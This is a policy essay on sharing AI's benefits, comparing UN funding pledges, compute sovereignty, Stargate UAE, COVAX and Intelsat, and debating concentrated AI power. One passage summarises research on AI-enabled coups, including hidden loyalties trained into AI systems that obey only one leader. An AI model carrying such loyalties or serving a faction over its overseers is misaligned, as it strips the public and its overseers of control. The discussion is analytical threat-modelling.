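| Global Dialogue, co-chairs' summary | Nobody signed it; 163 countries sent delegations | "observed" | None | None for funding | A second session planned for May 2027 |

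The Dialogue still gave many governments a hearing. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, noted that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity while other forums are shrinking. But Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the process cannot bind the United States or China, and will most help other countries that want compatible rules and shared tests.

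### A fund without money

The compact's clause on AI funding is unusually easy to check. Governments asked the secretary-general to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" and submit them to the General Assembly. The UN's tracking page for the compact, *Objective 5.9*, marks this milestone as completed because he submitted the report. A reader who saw only that entry might think that poorer countries had received support.

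The United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI that would begin with $1 billion to $3 billion. It sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where computing power and electricity are unreliable and experts are few, to tier 4, where countries train their own large models. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, and a few of them towards tier 2. A tier 1 country typically has some basic computing equipment in universities or government offices, a small pool of specialists and a few trials in fields such as health and farming.

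Full payment would therefore let the recipients adapt existing models, but not build frontier ones. The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island states. If they shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $3 billion every three weeks.

The report suggests raising the money by having large technology platforms voluntarily donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower rate. The report also suggests adapting a vaccine funding scheme in which donor countries made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. Because donors could not drop their pledges at any time, the World Bank could turn them into bonds, which made the money available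 before the donors had paid.

The UN also found that several announcements made by others in 2025 did not clearly identify where the money would come from. An AI summit in Africa had resolved early that year to create a $60 billion fund. Even if that fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, the UN found, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from any recent announcement.

In New Delhi, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, an amount he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News (2026). In Shanghai in July, he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) also reports that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated institutions for a separate network of training centres. The fund was still a proposal at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, five weeks before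 Guterres was due to leave office.

### The UN panel's warning and the objections from poorer countries

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its preliminary report on the first day of the Geneva Dialogue. The panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). It also found that AI governance was largely voluntary and mostly in the hands of companies. A few days earlier, Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) had reported a concern that uneven adoption could widen the gap between countries.

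Teaching countries to test AI systems themselves would help with both warnings, even though weak safeguards are a reason to spread AI slowly and inequality is a reason to spread it fast. The panel published a brief on this in November, summarised in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Testing in those languages shows where they fail, and being able to test a model also gives a country better grounds for refusing it.

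Civil society groups from poorer countries wanted more than training and tests. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) summarises a statement that two coalitions issued just before the Geneva meeting. They objected that poorer countries supply minerals, energy and cheap labour for AI but have no power over it, and that the many summits had failed to address this. Of their five demands, investment in "global public compute" would do most to spread capability. Another would apply the principle from climate agreements that all states share a responsibility but richer ones carry more of it. The coalitions also wrote that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of AI data centre capacity. Epoch AI's estimates are lower, at 71% for the five biggest American owners, but they also indicate that ownership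 is concentrated.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, made a similar objection in more diplomatic language. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that developing countries could become dependent on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data. The South Centre also asked for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress", which none of the four texts in the table contains.

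The Dialogue's co-chairs accepted part of this criticism. They concluded that countries need "capacity, not access alone", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They also recorded calls for investment in computing power, data and skills, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The critics' influence on the language of the UN process has not yet led to any change in budgets.

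At the November summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked for the right to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency as "a condition of the sale". That right would protect a small state from a dangerous system, but not from losing access to a useful one, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in the June 2026 cut-off.

### What Washington and Beijing offer

The American government's main offer is to help other countries buy American AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports programme. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government can support those it selects with loans and guarantees. One stated aim of the order is to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. Dennis and colleagues call this a geopolitical motive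 for sharing benefits, and warn that the same arrangements can be used to coerce. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

The United States has promised smaller sums through alliances. In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Australia, India and Japan endorsed a plan to widen access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific, and Trump cited a commitment of more than $85 million, according to EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes the Pax Silica declaration by the United States and nine partners. It came with a proposed $250 million fund, but it was unclear how the partners would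 finance it. Securing the supply of chips and minerals may help all ten countries, but it does not require any of them to share a model.

China's government puts more emphasis on the needs of poorer countries. Paraná's *Ai for the common good* (2026), published in a Chinese state magazine, recounts Xi Jinping's call for AI that helps these countries strengthen their own technological capacities. China also promotes a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in 2024 it promised to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. That promise was specific, but it was for training, which costs far less than chips. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) records that several heads of government attended in Shanghai that July, though such a statement normally doesn't commit attendees to anything.

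China's hardware offer is weak for now because Huawei cannot meet demand at home. China's most useful contribution has been open-weight models, which a Kenyan university, for example, can download and modify without permission. Chinese companies released these models largely for their own reasons, so one of the largest transfers of AI capability to other countries so far happened without a diplomatic promise behind it.

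### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Many governments now want "sovereign" AI, but the word can describe anything from a local data centre to a complete national industry. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, make it measurable by asking about three levels:

1. How much AI compute stands on the country's territory?
2. Which country do the companies that own the data centres come from?
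3. Which country do the companies that supply the chips come from?

Each level gives someone a different power. The state where a data centre stands can inspect it, tax it or cut off its electricity. The owner decides who may use the machines and at what price. The chip supplier, or its government, can refuse to supply more chips. These powers can conflict. For example, American law lets the authorities demand data from American cloud companies even if the servers are abroad.

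The researchers applied the questions to nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, but only 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training models. The count excludes private clusters and national supercomputers, so some countries have more than it shows, but most have none of this equipment even at the first level.

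A policy can raise a country on one level without changing the others. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* describes a form of sovereignty based on controlling flows across borders, which governments pursue by requiring data to stay in the country. A foreign company can comply by building a local data centre, so the country rises only on the first level. Canada's policy also aims at the second level. According to Stan (2026), in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*, it covers a larger share of companies' computing costs when they use machines owned and run in Canada. The fund now totals C$1 billion. Most of the chips will still be American unless Canada finds another supplier.

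Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell products under the label of AI sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often change how a country depends on foreign companies without ending that dependence. That dependence may still be worth accepting, because, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, a country behind the technological frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from trying to own it.

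### Stargate UAE

OpenAI began a programme called OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. It offers to help governments build local data centres and to provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens. OpenAI expects partner countries to invest in its wider network of data centres. The programme's first deal was Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati technology company G42 builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. The companies expected the first 200 megawatts to start up in 2026.

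| Level | Before the deal | After the deal, if the partners complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data centre stands | The UAE had some AI data centres | One of the world's largest AI sites is in Abu Dhabi |
| Who owns it | Emirati and foreign companies | An Emirati company builds the site, but American companies run it |
| Whose chips it needs | Mostly American, after G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment | American |

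The UAE rises a long way on the first level. The second is harder to judge because the company that owns a building may not decide what runs inside it, so an assessment of such a deal should also check who operates the machines. On the third level, the UAE depends on American export licences. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

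In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE, so most of the chips would add to American companies' capability. The UAE also agreed to finance or build data centres in the United States at least as powerful as its own.

The UAE does benefit from the deal. G42 gains experience and many chips, Emirati users get fast local service, and hosting so much American equipment gives the state some bargaining power. But a server in Abu Dhabi would not have protected Emirati users from an order like the one of June 2026, which applied to foreigners wherever they were. It seems that the computing infrastructure is now in more countries and its ownership is partly spread, but Washington can still stop the whole arrangement.

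### COVAX

Promises about AI are too recent to show how governments behave over a decade. Vaccines are a useful earlier case because governments and international organisations recorded both the pledges and the deliveries. COVAX was an international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, led by the vaccine alliance Gavi with the World Health Organization and others. In 2020 its organisers aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

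The table combines the scheme's own delivery figures with rounded estimates, based on Our World in Data, of how many people had received at least one dose from any source.

| By the end of | COVAX planned to deliver | COVAX had delivered | People vaccinated in low-income countries | People vaccinated in high-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 237 million doses | About 80 million | Under 1% | Over a third |
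| December 2021 | 2 billion | Under 1 billion | Under 10% | About three-quarters |
| December 2023 | No new target | Nearly 2 billion | About a third | About 80% |

COVAX eventually delivered almost the whole amount, but two years late, when most people in rich countries had long been vaccinated. Anyone who compared only the totals would miss the delay, which mattered as much as the quantity because the disease was killing people every week.

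Several things caused the delay. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply directly from manufacturers before COVAX had enough money to compete. The scheme relied heavily on one factory in India, and in March 2021 the Indian government restricted exports to deal with an outbreak at home. Donations were supposed to fill the gap, but by October 2021 rich countries had delivered only 261 million of the 1.8 billion doses they had promised, or 14%, according to the People's Vaccine Alliance, a campaign group. Many doses then arrived close to their expiry date. UNICEF reported that poorer countries refused more than 100 million in December 2021 alone, mainly for that reason.

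COVAX still supplied about three-quarters of the doses that low-income countries received, and Gavi credits it with preventing 2.7 million deaths in lower-income economies. But it distributed vaccines without sharing the ability to make them. Scientists at the South African company Afrigen reproduced Moderna's vaccine with backing from the World Health Organization but without Moderna's help. They did so in early 2022, after the worst of the shortage was over.

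### Intelsat

Control did spread at Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. Eleven countries signed its first agreements in August 1964, when the United States was far ahead in the technology. Each member paid for a share of the system and had votes in proportion to it. Comsat, an American company, received 61%, based on forecasts of telephone traffic. It also managed the system, and its share could not fall below 50.6% however many countries joined.

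Other members accepted this only as a temporary arrangement. New agreements took effect in 1973 and tied each member's share to its actual use of the satellites, with regular adjustments. In simplified form,

member's share = member's use ÷ total use

Suppose the United States uses 61 units of capacity and everyone else uses 39. If American use doubles to 122 and other countries' use quadruples to 156, the American share falls to 122 / 278, or about 44%, so the United States loses its majority despite making twice as many calls. The actual American share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s and a fifth by the late 1990s.

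The agreements had other safeguards. No member of the governing board could cast more than 40% of the votes, even if its share was larger. Every member state had one vote in a separate assembly, although the board made most of the important commercial decisions. The organisation's own staff took over Comsat's role as manager by the end of the 1970s.

The treaty gave several countries a real share of control over a system that one country had dominated. But votes depended on how much each country used the system, so countries with few telephones had little influence on the board. Owning part of a satellite also did not give a country the means to launch one, much as a country today might own a data centre and still need American chips. When France and West Germany wanted the United States to launch their Symphonie communications satellite in the early 1970s, the US government insisted that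 they not use it commercially in competition with Intelsat. That experience strengthened European support for the European-funded Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979.

Intelsat's member states held a share of control for almost 30 years. This ended in 2001, when Intelsat became a private company, partly under pressure from the US Congress and competing satellite operators.

### When power spread and when it did not

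The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had stronger terms than COVAX or Intelsat. It declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, reserved some mining areas for developing countries and an international enterprise, and obliged mining companies to share their technology on commercial terms. The United States and other industrial countries rejected these terms. A 1994 agreement removed the obligation to share technology, but the United States still did not join. By 2025 nobody had mined the seabed commercially, so there were no proceeds to share.

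Agreements on genetic resources show a similar imbalance. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) observes that poorer countries usually do not receive the benefits when researchers elsewhere use their genetic resources, for example to make products against a pandemic. Bird flu samples are a partial exception. Indonesia stopped sharing them in 2007 because it feared it could not afford the resulting vaccines. Four years later, the World Health Organization's members agreed on a system in which manufacturers that use such samples sign contracts to provide some vaccines or other benefits.

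The successful agreements gave the leading countries or companies something they could not easily get otherwise. An international telephone call needs a ground station at both ends, and foreign governments controlled one of them. Drug companies needed Indonesia's samples. Rich countries had moral and medical reasons to donate vaccines, but they did not need COVAX to vaccinate their own citizens. Strict wording does not explain which agreements succeeded, since the seabed agreement had the strictest rules of all and failed.

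Intelsat's formula mattered because, once it was in force, growth in other countries moved votes away from the United States without continued goodwill or a new negotiation. COVAX had no comparable rule, so its donors could decide each month how many doses to send.

AI differs from satellites in ways that make Intelsat hard to copy:

- An American AI company can serve customers in Kenya through the ordinary internet. It does not need the Kenyan government to build half of the system, so Kenya has less to bargain with.
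- Intelsat's members jointly bought each new generation of satellites. A vote over one AI model would soon lose its value unless it also covered the model's successors.
- Telephone satellites were not much use for attacking other countries. Sharing an AI model that can break into computer systems carries a risk that Intelsat's members did not face.

Some countries do have leverage. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures the chips and South Korea makes much of their memory. Gulf states offer electricity and money. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use the size of its market to demand better terms, perhaps on behalf of other countries. But these countries are not among the poorest, and they may prefer to bargain for themselves.

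The comparison with vaccines also fits chips better than it fits model weights. A chip or a vaccine dose given to one recipient is no longer available to another, and in a shortage governments may keep chips at home, as India did with vaccines. Copying model weights costs almost nothing, so a government that wanted to share AI could release an open model far more quickly than it could supply the chips to run it, provided the model was safe to release.

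### Measuring a promise between states

The indicator for these promises has two parts. The first is the delivery rate, the amount that arrived by the promised date divided by the amount pledged. COVAX's rate for 2021 was under 50%, though it came close to 100% two years later. A promise needs both an amount and a date to have a delivery rate, so the Paris and New Delhi texts cannot be scored until someone adds them.

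The second part compares the recipient's position on the three levels of compute sovereignty before and after delivery. Suppose a richer state promises a poorer one 10,000 AI chips by the end of 2028, and 6,000 have arrived by then. A foreign cloud company owns 5,000 of them, and a public university owns the other 1,000.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the country | 500 | 6,500 |
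| AI chips that local organisations own and operate | 500 | 1,500 |
| AI chips it can replace without American approval | 0 | 0 |

Of the promised chips, 60% were delivered, but only 10% came under local ownership. The foreign company's 5,000 chips may improve services for the whole country, but they mainly increase its use of AI. The university's 1,000 chips are a small step towards capability, since researchers can train modest models on them without asking a cloud provider, but they are far too few to train a frontier model.

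The third row will rarely change, because very few countries can make advanced chips. A country can still improve its position by being able to buy from suppliers in more than one jurisdiction.

Both measurements need repeating after about five years, when many of the first chips will be due for replacement. The promise has produced something lasting if the university can then pay for new chips and get permission to import them, without waiting for another donation.

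## Whether benefits can last without a share of control

If a few companies and governments kept all the capability to build advanced AI but shared enough of the wealth to make everyone on Earth rich, most people would still lose their say in what the economy produces. Anyone who values self-government would count that as a loss. People who care only about living standards would lose nothing unless the holders stopped sharing, which they might do once sharing no longer benefited them.

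### Why the powerful have shared

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep economies and states working in their interest. They can act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also have influence because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed protects people more than voting does, and that this is easy to miss because nobody has lived without that protection.

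Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, describe the same dependence as a return on investment. Put simply, a government gains by spending on a citizen if

t × g + p > c

where c is the cost, g is the resulting rise in the citizen's earnings, t is the tax rate, and p is what the spending is worth to the rulers politically, through votes won or unrest avoided. Suppose schooling costs €100,000, raises lifetime earnings by €400,000 and the tax rate is 30%. The government gets €120,000 back, so it profits even if p is zero. If AI does most jobs and schooling raises earnings by only €50,000, the government gets €15,000 back. Political pressure or goodwill then has to justify the other €85,000.

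History partly supports this account. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare, in which scarce bronze weapons favoured a small elite in chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry forces, and economic inequality fell. But rulers who need people do not always treat them generously. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience.

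Rich democracies also spend around 8% of national income on public pensions, mostly for people who have stopped working and will never serve as soldiers. Pensioners vote, so p can be large even when g is close to zero. Drago and Laine could answer that pensioners live among millions of workers whom the state still needs. No country has tested whether voters keep their influence when hardly anyone works.

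### Whether AI would end the dependence

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may compete with people at nearly every mental task, leaving little other work to move to. Drago and Laine quote a forecaster who sees roughly a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls halfway, the dependence weakens but does not end. In the example above, schooling still pays for itself if it raises earnings by more than about €333,000.

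AI could also reduce p, the political pressure. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power but failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train hidden loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. A small group could also keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy to itself. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so these scenarios rest on reasoning. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends giving several independent parties access to the strongest capabilities, which would also help the benefits last.

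If AI makes goods extremely cheap, the cost c also falls, and a little goodwill may be enough to cover it. This is plausible for medicine designs or software, which cost almost nothing to copy, but less so for housing and food, because AI companies might bid up the price of land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. Drago and Laine add that rivalry between states has no natural stopping point, so even a very rich government may feel it can't afford to be generous.

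Sharing that depends on goodwill can also end whenever leadership changes. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that selfish holders replace generous ones. If nobody can remove the selfish holders, the chance that sharing continues is 36% after 50 years and 13% after 100. If the public can replace them after four years on average, generous holders are in charge about 93% of the time in the long run. The 2% is invented, but the difference between the two cases does not depend on how sincere the first holders are, because a share of control protects the public against their successors.

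### Evidence from oil states

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a source like oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine think AI could turn most countries into rentier states. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

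Norway's place in that comparison is evidence that revenue alone does not determine how a country fares. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already more democratic did not.

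Autocracies also differ widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to threats of revolt. Oman's sultan had faced a serious rebellion and provided public services to win support.

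Other evidence is weaker than it looks. Drago and Laine mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has widespread extreme poverty despite $24 trillion of untapped minerals. But untapped minerals give rulers no income, and decades of war are a simpler explanation for the poverty. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

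Oil states therefore support a modest version of the argument. Rulers who do not need their people's work can neglect them, but strong institutions or a credible threat can prevent it. AI could be worse than oil. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and they have a reason to develop other industries because they expect the oil to run out. A more hopeful difference is that an open model, unlike an oil field, can be copied by anyone with the hardware.

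The best outcome Drago and Laine foresee without reform is a world like a richer, more unequal Norway, where nobody can move up by working. A family's position would depend on something like having an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

### When concentration becomes extreme

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) calls power concentration "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group must use the power to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the result must be "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The paper's examples include a developer that makes its AI widely available but still captures almost all of the economic benefit.

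They describe five ways such power could become entrenched. The last column of the table adds a sign outsiders could look for.

| Route | What has limited power until now | What AI could change | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitary leadership | Leaders needed generals, officials or executives, who could turn on them | Loyal AI systems carry out orders directly | Fewer people have to agree before an order takes effect |
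| Human redundancy | People could withhold work, purchases or military service | Machines do the work and the fighting | Strikes no longer win concessions |
| Entrenched superiority | Rivals caught up | A lead in AI renews itself | Independent developers fall further behind |
| Values lock-in | Leaders died and attitudes changed | AI systems go on applying the values they started with | No outside body can change the rules an AI system follows |
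| Technological dependency | People could use something else | The alternatives disappear | The cost of a cut-off keeps rising |

Today's concentration does not meet the definition. Even the June 2026 cut-off lasted less than three weeks. The third route has the most evidence, since METR found that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. Nobody can confirm that an order is irreversible until attempts to reverse it have failed, so the five routes are more useful than the definition as early warnings.

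### The case for few holders

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states should let defensive technologies spread widely but restrict any that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. With AI guidance, a similar group might make an engineered virus, which would spread while scientists were still looking for a cure. Power grids and water systems are also hard to defend, because many run on software that operators have not patched for years.

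The danger grows with the number of holders. If each holder independently has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 0.5% with five holders and 63% with a thousand. This is a strong argument against giving everyone the weights of a model that can design a virus. It is a much weaker argument against going from five holders to fifteen, which would raise the yearly risk to about 1.5%. Some people might accept that increase in exchange for less concentrated power, especially if the new holders were more careful than average.

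Competition can also make each holder less careful. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a chance of disaster above 10% if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Two competitors are enough for a race, so this is an argument for a single holder or a binding agreement, not merely for a small number of holders.

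A small industry is easier to inspect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that this advantage would shrink if developers learned to train frontier models with much less computing power or on chips spread across many sites.

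But inspecting a company is easier than overruling it. A regulator watching three companies can learn a lot about each, but it can hardly shut one down if that company runs half the country's hospitals. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to leaving such decisions to well-meaning companies. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he writes, "Good intentions are not a governance system." He thinks safety depends on many researchers finding one another's mistakes, and he wants a publicly and privately funded research commons with its own large supply of compute.

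Konwinski compares this with the open protocols of the early internet, which let anyone build on it without permission. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a few companies came to dominate the search, advertising and cloud computing businesses built on those protocols. He concedes that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. It would still add a party that could build and study large models independently.

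### One Western project or several

Hendrycks and colleagues want few holders of AI capability, but they reject a monopoly. In 2024, an advisory commission to the US Congress proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would not wait while the United States built a decisive weapon, and that it might sabotage the data centres. They think the threat of such sabotage already deters both countries from seeking dominance, much as nuclear weapons deter attack. This gives a strong state a kind of veto over its rival's AI, but Kenya has no such veto because it can't make a comparable threat.

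Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their projects. Western companies would stop racing one another. Pooling their chips might extend the lead over China and leave time for caution, but China might respond by pooling its own. A single project could have better security, but it would be a more tempting target for spies. Forethought could not tell whether merging would, on balance, increase or reduce racing with China or the risk of theft.

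The effect on power was clearer. A single merged project would have no competitor able to expose its misconduct, and little commercial reason to sell its best models to outsiders. Its designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But these safeguards would be policies, and a government can reverse a policy more easily than it can create a new competitor. Forethought tentatively concluded that merging the projects would do more harm than good, but warned against being confident either way.

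Experts take the dangers on both sides seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts did this in three rounds and saw one another's reasons between rounds. They rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and power centralisation among the five most severe risks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, and from competitive dynamics at 16.6%.

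With practical countermeasures in place, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for power centralisation but fell below 10% for competition. This suggests they thought competition would be easier to fix than concentrated power. The estimates are opinions, and "catastrophe" covered anything from $100 billion in losses to a global democratic collapse, so they cannot be used to decide which danger should take priority.

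### Middle positions

One compromise is to let many people use AI while its owners guard the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues would let virologists, for example, use dangerous capabilities after an identity check, and would let companies withdraw access from anyone who abused it. Anthropic's current practice is close to this. The arrangement reduces misuse, but the companies' power to withdraw access makes the benefits insecure.

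Hendrycks and colleagues write that sharing wealth alone "can prove fleeting" if governments later withhold it, so they suggest giving each citizen a digital key to a portion of the country's compute. Only that citizen could activate it or lease it to others. If a third of citizens refused, a third of that compute would stop, much as a strike stops a factory. The keys would have to cover a fixed share of all compute. If they covered a fixed number of chips, and the world's compute kept tripling every year, their share would shrink by a factor of 243 within five years. The keys would also have to be impossible for data centre owners to bypass.

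Another approach is to have many overseers for a few projects. Belfield proposes an international agency to monitor frontier training, backed by an agreement that only countries with certified regulation may import advanced chips. The United States, its allies and companies would eventually run frontier training together and share the benefits. The import rule would give importers a strong reason to comply, but it would also give the countries that make the chips even more power over them.

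Forethought has drafted the most detailed plan of this kind in its working papers, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Its *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government. *An international project to develop AGI* therefore proposes placing that project under a treaty modelled on Intelsat. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, about 170 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

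| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% |

Votes generally follow equity, so the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Intelsat's permanent agreements prevented any member from doing this by capping each member's votes. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The summary of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty text omits this. Without that requirement, the United States might be able to make even major decisions alone, because companies would get no votes for their shares. If companies bought the whole 23%, the 10% carried no votes either, and the treaty counted only votes that members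 could cast, the United States would have 52 out of 67 votes, or 78%.

Countries in good standing that did not join would receive a share of profits and access to some models but would have no influence over decisions, so the distribution would be nominal for them.

As a further, technical safeguard, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founding members, perhaps by a method called Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member receives one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height, but any two points fix the line and therefore the key. More complicated curves can require five or six members to cooperate. The founders would also have switches to shut down the data centres.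 These switches matter because someone has to reassemble the weights to run the model and could copy them then.

The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A fixed date is better than a promise to share control eventually, but the draft does not specify what happens if the members miss it. By then, the United States might have little reason to give anything up. A default would help, such as a rule that the US share of votes falls to 30% on the deadline unless two-thirds of the members agree on something else. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and has become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may make AI safe enough.

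### What each side would have to show

Anyone arguing that only a few holders should control frontier AI would have to identify capabilities that attackers could use faster than defenders could respond, and show that a somewhat larger group could not guard them. They would also need a credible way to remove a holder that abused its position. Restricting one dangerous capability, such as virus design, needs much less justification than restricting all frontier development to the same few holders. The argument also has to be made again when defences improve.

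Those who want more holders of AI capability would have to show that the new holders can protect their model weights and be held accountable for misuse. They should also explain how a share of control would make the benefits last, since a country with 0.1% of the votes in an international project has almost no protection. If labour's share of income fell steadily and governments came to rely on taxes from AI companies, a later decline in public services, even in established democracies, would make the dependence argument much stronger. If services instead held up for decades, the argument would be much weaker.

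This debate is possible only if the holders of AI capability admit that they are concentrating it. Hendrycks and colleagues name the people they want to exclude and give their reasons, so a critic can dispute whether AI favours attackers. A company that describes the same concentration as sharing gives critics much less to test. In 2016, for example, outsiders could not answer Sutskever's safety argument for withholding OpenAI's science because he made it in a private email.

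## Combining the indicators into a test

Outsiders can compare a company's promises with what happens afterwards, even if they can't read its private emails. Some observations help much more than others. For example, knowing that a company's chatbot works in most countries doesn't help much, because that could be true whether the company intends to share the ability to build such systems or to keep it.

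### How much an observation can reveal

The *likelihood ratio* measures how well an observation separates two explanations. For real and nominal distribution, it is

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if distribution is real ÷ probability of the observation if distribution is nominal

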